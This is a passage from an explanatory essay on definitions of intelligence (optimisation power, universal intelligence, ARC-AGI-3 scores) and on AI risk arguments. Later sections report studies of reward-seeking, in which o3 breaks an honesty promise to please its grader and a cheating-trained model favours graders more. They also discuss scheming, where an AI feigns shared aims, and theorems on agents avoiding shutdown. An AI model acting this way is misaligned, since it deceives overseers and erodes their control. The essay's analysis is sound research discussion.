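Krakauer's other evidence is that most correlations turn negative once the general factor is removed, but the average correlation of −0.24 is close to what the method produces automatically. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative, because competition mathematics and PhD-level science still correlate positively (+0.59),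 as do school arithmetic and writing code (+0.53). There are therefore probably some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

One number is often enough to forecast a model's benchmark score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* gives each model a single capability score and finds that this score predicts results well. It also cites an analysis of similar data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

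A model with a high general score can still fail in ways that would be surprising in a person. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves and didn't have to remember where they had looked. Every model had that record, but several had trouble using the information in front of them and scored near zero on the hard version with images.

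Another test was Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid reasoning in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The models' scores on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on ordinary benchmarks. This is weak evidence because there were so few models, but it is consistent with the Fly-Q objection that a test may be informative about people but give little information about a machine's general ability.

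### Whether minds fall on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works for a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this capacity into a single number, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, give each type a weight and combine the scores. Equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

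Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours tasks that humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but do arithmetic slowly, and they can't sense electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. They argue that one absurd mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

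Their argument is strongest when each of two minds is better than the other at something. When one is at least as good at everything, the choice of weights doesn't affect their order. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten of the Hendrycks abilities, so it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. Strong correlations between benchmarks also make the choice of weights less important. Placing minds on a single line is therefore a reasonable approximation for comparing language models on ordinary benchmarks, but a much worse one for comparing a language model with a person or a bee.

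Optimisation power ranks results on a single scale when the task, preferences and baseline are fixed. Bits are a common unit, so scores from different tasks can be added, but the sum implicitly gives more weight to tasks with larger search spaces. Entering the right password scores 37.6 bits, the chess game 160, and Ord's string of matching bits nearly 10 million, so the total would depend almost entirely on who could print the string. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight, in an attempt to choose the weights without reference to humans.

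Yudkowsky's definition does not need a total score, because he accepted that some pairs of minds may have no ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case therefore does not refute his definition, which is close to their own. It does count against claims that depend on distances between minds, such as the claim that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is small. A forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially also needs a unit and a zero, because "twice as intelligent" has no meaning without them.

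## Comparison with definitions by tasks, environments and learning

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky listed what he wanted from a definition of intelligence and admitted that his own fell short. A good definition should separate what intelligence does from what an intelligent thing looks like. It should measure amounts of intelligence and not be specific to humans. It should let an observer compare minds that want different things, and work out what a mind wants by watching it. Creative shortcuts should earn credit even if they break the rules of a game. A mind that could enclose a star to collect its energy should score very highly, but not something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. Yudkowsky also thought it would be nice to have a practical test.

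Optimisation power lets an observer compare two minds with different goals by how few possible outcomes each would rank at least as highly as the one it achieved, whereas average utility has no natural unit or zero. But Yudkowsky wrote of the requirement for a practical test that his definition "tosses this out the window", and he thought that such testing conflicts with some of the other requirements. A test needs a fixed set of permitted moves, which rules out some shortcuts, and a fixed standard of success, which rules out unfamiliar goals.

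A measure based on bits alone also fails the wagon requirement, since a trivial program that prints Ord's constant string scores nearly 10 million bits. Requiring breadth excludes that program, but Yudkowsky's partial ordering of minds doesn't provide the amounts he wanted.

A definition can miss some of these requirements and still be useful. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that when people make a vague concept precise, the result can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) judges six definitions by Carnap's standards: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. For example, defining intelligence as how fast a person runs 100 metres would be exact and simple but nothing like what people mean by the word. Chen prefers a definition that combines predicting the future with benefiting from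 the predictions, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's account of intelligence as predicting and steering.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

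- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
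- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

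One of their environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns 16 times as much as resting on that turn would. The rewards halve each turn, which keeps the total finite. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever and collect less than a fifth as much as one that repeatedly climbs and slides.

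Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, which gives it little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything in simpler environments. They rank it below a very basic program that records which action has produced the best rewards after each observation. Their formula specifies the domains and their weights, which "efficient cross-domain optimization" does not.

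The table compares the formula with optimisation power.

| | Universal intelligence | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | An agent, averaged over all computable environments | One outcome or plan |
| Where the goals come from | The environment supplies rewards | An observer infers or supplies a preference ordering |
| Measure of success | Expected total reward | Rarity under the baseline distribution |
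| What someone must choose | A reference machine | A baseline distribution |
| Cost of computation | Ignored | Ignored in the bits, but included in the definition of intelligence |

Universal intelligence supplies the rewards, so an agent can't raise its score by having easy preferences. When intelligence is measured in bits, someone whose favourite outcome is watching television can score many bits every evening. But an agent that pursued its own goals brilliantly and ignored the supplied rewards would have a low universal intelligence. The definition therefore doesn't meet Yudkowsky's requirement that we should be able to recognise a mind with unfamiliar goals.

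The two measures also treat easy success differently. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every agent gets full marks there, but its optimisation power would be zero, because acting at random does just as well.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They also thought that a definition doesn't need to mention limits on computation if those limits are unavoidable, and that if someone found a way around them, the resulting machines would still be intelligent. Their definition works for judging what a machine can do, but it doesn't help us tell whether a machine does better because of its design or because it has more resources, which is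 why Yudkowsky included resources in his.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing an agent in a random sample of environments. A related test, the C-Test, replaces K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. People or machines taking the test continue sequences of letters, from "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m) to harder ones such as "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (the answer is d). But the test covers only prediction, whereas universal intelligence also requires acting.

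### The choice of reference machine

The reference machine is roughly the programming language in which the formula measures program length. Legg and Hutter accepted that changing it could reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that without such a restriction the score is "entirely subjective".

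Their proof uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

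Making the description of every other environment only about ten bits longer shifts the weight this far. A constant of ten bits barely matters for the complexity of a long string, but here it moves the best agent almost to the bottom of the ranking.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. For the agent that does nothing, this machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then stops all rewards forever.

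These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't solve this problem, for the reason Ord gave about programming languages.

Yudkowsky's baseline distribution has the same weakness, since someone has to choose the probabilities before calculating a score. But a baseline is often easier to defend because it describes one situation. An experimenter can watch what happens to a messy room without the tidying robot, but nobody can observe how often each possible environment occurs.

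### Definitions by tasks

Most proposed tests of machine intelligence avoid this problem by using tasks that people already care about. The best known is the Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. A machine passes if human judges can't reliably tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Yudkowsky compared this to defining flight as being indistinguishable from a bird. Anything that met that definition would have to be able to fly, but the definition wouldn't help someone build an aeroplane.

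Legg and Hutter add that a machine may have to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic to pass the Turing test, which makes the test one of humanness. The result also depends on the judges. One judge classified a person as a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, notes that the test works best for machines at or below human level. A machine far above that level would have to hide its abilities to pass.

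OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a better guide to what a machine can do, since customers usually care about the result rather than whether the worker resembles a person. It also lets the machine take many creative shortcuts. But the list of tasks depends on prices, which change as machines improve. Companies once paid many clerks to do arithmetic that a calculator now does for almost nothing. The definition also doesn't count achieving goals that nobody would pay for.

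In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate performance and generality separately. The performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. A system is general if it can do a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated Deep Blue as a 99th-percentile narrow system and the ChatGPT of that time as an emerging general one.

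Rating performance and generality separately avoids having to decide whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than a chatbot. But someone still has to choose the tasks before placing a system on the scale, and the top level groups machines slightly better than every human with those that are vastly better. Task-based definitions fix the goals and the standard of success, which makes them testable but prevents them from meeting Yudkowsky's requirements about unfamiliar goals.

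### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Like Yudkowsky, he considered the resources a system uses, but mainly its prior knowledge and experience. A chess program that can't learn still has optimisation power, but under Chollet's definition its skill alone doesn't make it intelligent.

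The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests based on this idea. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two completed.

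The score for a level compares the number of actions a typical successful person took, h, with the number the AI took, a:

S = (h/a)²

If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent for that level. An AI that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops unusually quick solutions from distorting the total. Only actions in the game count, so the AI can reason without limit between them.

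These games are also among the few tasks AI companies care about for which we can calculate Yudkowsky's bits. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts, which makes winning it worth 8.5 bits. The designers generally limited random play to one win in 10,000 attempts, or 13.3 bits, but allowed more luck in the opening levels. A game with this first level and four more at the limit would take about 62 bits to complete.

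A person and an AI that both complete the game get the same number of bits if the preference ordering only ranks winning above losing. If it also ranks quicker wins higher, the faster player gets more bits, because random play wins quickly less often than it wins at all.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. A player that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7 per cent. By November a model had reached 100 per cent, though only with a setup adapted for its developer's models.

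| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July score comes from The Decoder, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

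The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. A model can keep notes it writes for itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large improvement from these changes with GPT-5.6 Sol.

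*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent to the software around the model (the harness). This goes too far, because the adapted setup contains no information about the games, and Astra still had to work out the rules. The adapted setup is also closer to how people played, since they could remember their earlier reasoning. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

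Some other harnesses do contain strategies for particular games. In one game, a harness that researchers designed by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in another the model scored zero with or without the harness. Much of the improvement in the first game reflects the researchers' intelligence rather than the model's.

Under Chollet's definition, the rise is strong evidence of progress. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once the best models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won.

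Chollet's definition requires taking into account what a model learned in training, but the scores don't do this. Google's Gemini 3 had earlier used the correct colours for the numbers in an older ARC test, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours, which suggests that it had seen many similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ from the public ones to reduce this problem, but a model could still have practised on many other unfamiliar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

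Efficiency also depends on which resource we count. The same Astra run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used about half as many actions as the human players but cost about 25 times as much. If both actions and money count, Yudkowsky's partial ordering can't rank Astra against the human players on these games. It does rank Astra far above the March models on them, if each had a similar budget. His definition also requires success in many domains, and a set of grid games is only a small sample of those.

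The games directly add almost nothing to a model's universal intelligence score. If the shortest program for a game takes 10,000 bits, the game's weight is 2^(−10,000). But a model that can learn so many unfamiliar games will probably also do well in simpler environments, which have much more weight. How much its score should rise depends on the reference machine.

The results provide the least evidence about economically valuable work, since few jobs require working out the rules of grid games. In October 2026 the news site EconoTimes pointed out that the results did not settle whether GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and that OpenAI had not reported a result for the model on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks.

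## The risk argument from small targets among values and plans

Two arguments connect Yudkowsky's definition to the danger of powerful AI. The values argument is that good futures are such a small target that an AI aiming slightly off will miss them. The plans argument is that most plans that could achieve a very ambitious goal would kill people as a side effect.

### Values that are almost right

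The values argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI of any level of ability could have almost any goal.
2. Futures that people would value are a tiny share of the possible ones.
3. The stronger an optimiser is, the more it confines the future to the top of its own preference ordering.
4. Developers will not manage to give an AI exactly human preferences.
5. If an ordering differs even slightly from ours, the outcomes at the top of it contain little of what we value.
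6. A strong enough AI would therefore bring about a future that is nearly worthless to people.

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. It claims only that such combinations are possible. *Counting Arguments and AI* criticizes the wider argument but accepts this basic form of the thesis as roughly correct, though it adds that ability and goals are sometimes related.

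Suppose one possible future in a million would be good for people, which makes good futures a target of 20 bits. Suppose also that an AI can reach the best trillionth of futures by its own ranking, a target of 40 bits. A good result is certain if the AI's ranking is the same as ours, but the chance is still one in a million if its ranking is unrelated to ours. The argument therefore depends on what happens when an AI shares most but not all of our preferences.

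Yudkowsky called human value "fragile" in 2009 because he thought small changes to it would lead to terrible worlds. For example, an AI might want people to be safe, healthy and comfortable, but place no value on variety. At first it would do a lot of good, because there is plenty of illness to cure. But the future it ranks highest might be one in which everyone repeats the same pleasant day forever. The missing preference does the most damage once the AI is powerful enough to bring that future about.

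### An optimiser with power k

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalised this idea in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. People give each state of the world, x, a value f(x), and the AI gives it a value g(x). The AI starts from a baseline distribution p that gives every state a nonzero probability. The AI's optimising power is a number k ≥ 0.

At k = 0 the baseline stays as it was. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. One optimiser that meets these conditions gives each state the probability

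p(x) e^(k g(x)) / Σ p(y) e^(k g(y))

where the sum covers every state y.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches, with a train approaching each. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the formula gives these average values to people:

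| Optimising power k | AI that shares human values | AI that is wrong about the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With four equally likely settings, an outcome can score at most 2 bits, however large k is, so k is not a count of bits.

Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if, for every baseline and every optimiser, expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. They then ask whether g could still be catastrophic if training guaranteed some resemblance between f and g.

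In a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass training if it is allowed to be wrong about even one state. A railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and an error on one of them would be enough. If people use at least three different ratings and rate m states as perfect, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about at least m + 1 states, because it must misjudge all m perfect states and at least one other.

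Their result for a continuous, bounded world is bleaker. Even if training guarantees that g is arbitrarily close to f over an arbitrarily large share of the world, short of all of it, some g that meets the guarantee is catastrophic. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to f at the state people like least, where a strong enough optimiser ends up.

The third case assumes that value depends on several attributes and that the AI aims for more of every attribute people want more of, though it may trade them off differently than people would. For example, a restaurant AI that aims for both more meals and higher customer satisfaction could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The AI will always end up in a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so the outcome can be no worse than the worst of those states.

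These proofs show that catastrophic values can pass, not that they are likely to. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural, and under a strong guarantee they expect the most natural candidates for g to suit people well. To calculate a probability, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each g. They considered favouring simple functions, but simplicity depends on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

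The results also describe what happens as optimisation power grows without limit. A quantiliser, a design that Cross and colleagues recommend studying, limits its power by picking at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the very best. If the spike covers a trillionth of the baseline and the quantiliser picks from the best thousandth, its chance of landing on the spike is at most one in a billion. This protection requires giving up most of its optimisation power, and it is weak if bad outcomes make up a large share of the best options.

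### Plans that succeed

The plans argument doesn't require the AI to have a strange goal. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which Rob Bensinger wrote in April 2023, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with short plans more likely than long ones. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as building software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. His reasoning is roughly this:

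1. Achieving such a goal usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do great damage.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.
3. People's bodies, food, air and sunlight are resources, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI.
4. Most plans that would succeed would therefore kill people.
5. Current methods are on course to produce AI whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of brilliant humans.
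6. Acting on such an AI's plans would therefore probably kill everyone.

Premise 2 is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals. On this account, the danger doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious or hates anyone. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe but thinks the vast majority are not.

The share of successful plans that seize resources depends on how much seizing them helps. Suppose harmless plans succeed one time in a thousand, while plans that seize resources succeed half the time. Suppose also that the instructions to seize resources make a plan 10 bits longer, and so 1,024 times less likely to come up. Only about a third of the successful plans would then seize resources. If harmless plans succeed only one time in a million, the share rises to 99.8 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest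 for goals that are almost impossible to achieve without seizing a lot of resources.

Many hard goals can be reached without taking over large amounts of resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) recounts an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. But in 2026, OpenAI's internal model produced its Navier–Stokes proof without any such takeover. A proof can be a target of thousands of bits and still take only a modest amount of computing, so the number of bits alone doesn't show that a plan is dangerous.

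### Power-seeking in a small example

Turner and colleagues proved a version of instrumental convergence. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Its behaviour is optimal if it collects the largest possible total, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

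POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more later rewards count.
- V* is the largest total reward the agent can get when it starts in s.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't affect.
- E is the average over the possible sets of rewards.

The fraction at the front converts a total over time into an average per step.

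Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

Suppose a patient agent has to choose between shutdown and a room with two states, and can settle in either state once it enters the room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 states, each with a different reward, shutdown would be best in only one in 100 assignments.

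The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of all those that follow another, differing only in the labels on the states, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown leaves a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. The search space is in effect the set of possible reward functions, and those that make an agent accept shutdown are a small target.

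### Thorstad's case against the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that AI systems would keep their options open. It has to show that a wide range of them would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

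An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares addresses harm more directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the AI gives each region a weight. The AI strips a region of resources if it values what it can gain elsewhere more than it values the region. Thorstad replies that this is dangerous only if the region where humans live has a low weight, and that designers could make the weight high. That is easy in the model, but nobody can set such a weight directly in a neural network. Bensinger writes that current methods mostly let developers adjust behaviour, which is only a proxy for what they want.

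Thorstad's best objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues uses an environment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two. If all twelve rewards are different, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten of every twelve arrangements. By the same counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland, where they are harmless.

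If a capable agent would see that all ten states amount to the same thing, as a defender of the theorem could say, then the number of states is little help in predicting whether an agent would accept shutdown. If the number does predict behaviour, developers have an easy fix, which is to build a Dreamland.

Thorstad adds that the theorems ignore whether an agent has any morals. A person who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would favour doing something terrible, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to do it. He accepts that an AI might understand morality without being moved by it, and says that anyone who expects this must argue for it.

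He is right that the theorems don't establish the premise the risk argument needs. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and left it to later work to extend the results from optimal agents to trained ones. But this gap in the proof is not evidence that trained systems will be safe. Their safety depends on which reward functions and goals arise.

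### Counting before knowing the process

Dreamland works by splitting one outcome into ten. In the same way, a list of a billion impossible worlds could give a rock 30 bits. Both arguments for danger have this baseline problem. Hitting a small target is improbable only if the system comes from something like a random draw, so both arguments need to include a description of what the draw is from.

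Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, made this point against a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. That argument holds that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. They replied with a parody in which, of the networks that fit their training data, a great many fail on all other data and only a few work on it, so training should almost always produce networks that fail on new data.

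Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Among all the functions that get the 992 problems right, only one also gets all the others right, so it is a target of about 1.4 billion bits. Such networks do generalise to new problems, although counting functions would lead us to expect them to do no better than chance.

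Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for bad networks, ones that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than a coin toss on new data. They found many close to the network that ordinary training had reached, which was right 98.5 per cent of the time. Training therefore passed through a region containing many bad networks without ending at one.

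Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. People can divide up the possibilities in different ways, and the rule can then give different probabilities for the same event. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen, which the word "random" doesn't specify. It is 1/3 for a chord between two random points on the edge, 1/2 for a chord drawn through a random point on a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 for a chord whose midpoint is a random point in the disc.

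*Counting Arguments and AI* compares the values argument with the creationist mistake of leaving out selection. The essay argues that warnings about AI repeat this mistake when they start from the vast number of possible minds. Developers train systems largely on human writing instead of drawing from that space, and each system resembles the one before it, so people can study each system before they build the next.

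The comparison is fair to arguments that rest only on the size of the space, but less fair to Yudkowsky, who had criticised creationists for the same mistake and never thought that AI developers pick minds at random. The values argument depends mainly on whether training selects for an AI's goals or only for its behaviour.

### What a better count would need

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that we should count programs, or settings of a network, instead of the functions they compute. If a system has 1,000 bits of memory, a rule for addition that takes 100 bits leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain the rule. A table of memorised answers that takes 500 bits leaves 500 free, so only 2⁵⁰⁰ settings contain the table. The rule has 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many settings, so this way of counting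 correctly predicts that networks generalise.

This answers the parody, but it also turns the count into an argument about simplicity. One reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* corrected Bensinger's picture in a similar way, saying that training is more like a random draw from the simple networks that fit the data than from all the networks that fit it. The argument then depends on whether the goals people intend are simpler for a neural network than the alternatives.

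A reply to Belrose and Pope argues that the simplest possible goal would have nothing to do with human welfare, and that an AI with almost any goal could score well in training by scheming. It concedes that scheming takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that the argument has little force unless an AI is capable of such planning.

Another reader pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an AI learned to play a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ran to the right and ignored it. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of the training levels was enough for the AI to learn to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels.

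A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that almost any way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone adds a lot of specific information. The author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours not killing people the way evolution favours legs.

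Both are right, and the formula in bits helps show why. If a friendly goal takes 1,000 bits to pick out, training has to supply at least that much relevant information. Human writing contains far more information than that, but a training example is relevant only if the intended goal and some other goal would lead to different behaviour in it. Because the coin was always on the right, the training examples supplied no bits about whether the AI's goal was to get the coin.

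### What training has selected for

In training, an automated grader scores an AI's answers. An AI that tries to do what people want and one that tries to score well behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards one behavior and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning toward what it was taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

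The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open-weight model that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to OpenAI's o3, using versions from several points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

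| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

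These results support premise 4 of the values argument, since training moved the model towards a target close to, but not the same as, the intended one. They don't support the idea that the model's goal is drawn at random, because researchers had predicted the specific goal of pleasing the grader, and it arose because training rewards it. The results come from a model without safety training, so they don't show how strongly a released model would favour the grader. Højmark and colleagues also warn that ordinary training may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks.

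A theoretical explanation is that a trick for one kind of task earns reward only on that kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. If real training works like this, the variety that makes an AI better at many things could also make it more likely to seek reward. A trait's rarity before training would also be a poor guide to how common it will be afterwards.

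Rewarding models for cheating seems to strengthen their tendency to follow a grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests during training. On average, the unmodified model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points, while the cheating version's shifted by 86.

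Training against bad behaviour may also carry over poorly to new situations. In a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for the worry that such training may change only what a model believes is rewarded in particular settings, and not its preferences. That matters most for situations developers can't rehearse, such as one where an AI could gain power that nobody could take back.

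## The argument that the better optimiser prevails

An AI with bad goals is dangerous only if it can get its way against people who want something else. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as skill at steering events towards preferred outcomes seems to imply that it could, because when two sides want incompatible outcomes, the more intelligent side should usually win. It may also win by means the other side did not foresee, since anyone who could foresee a better player's winning moves would play just as well. On this argument, people should expect to lose to a much more intelligent AI even if they can't say how, just as they can predict a win for Kasparov without knowing his moves.

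### Tigers, asteroids and a kicked computer

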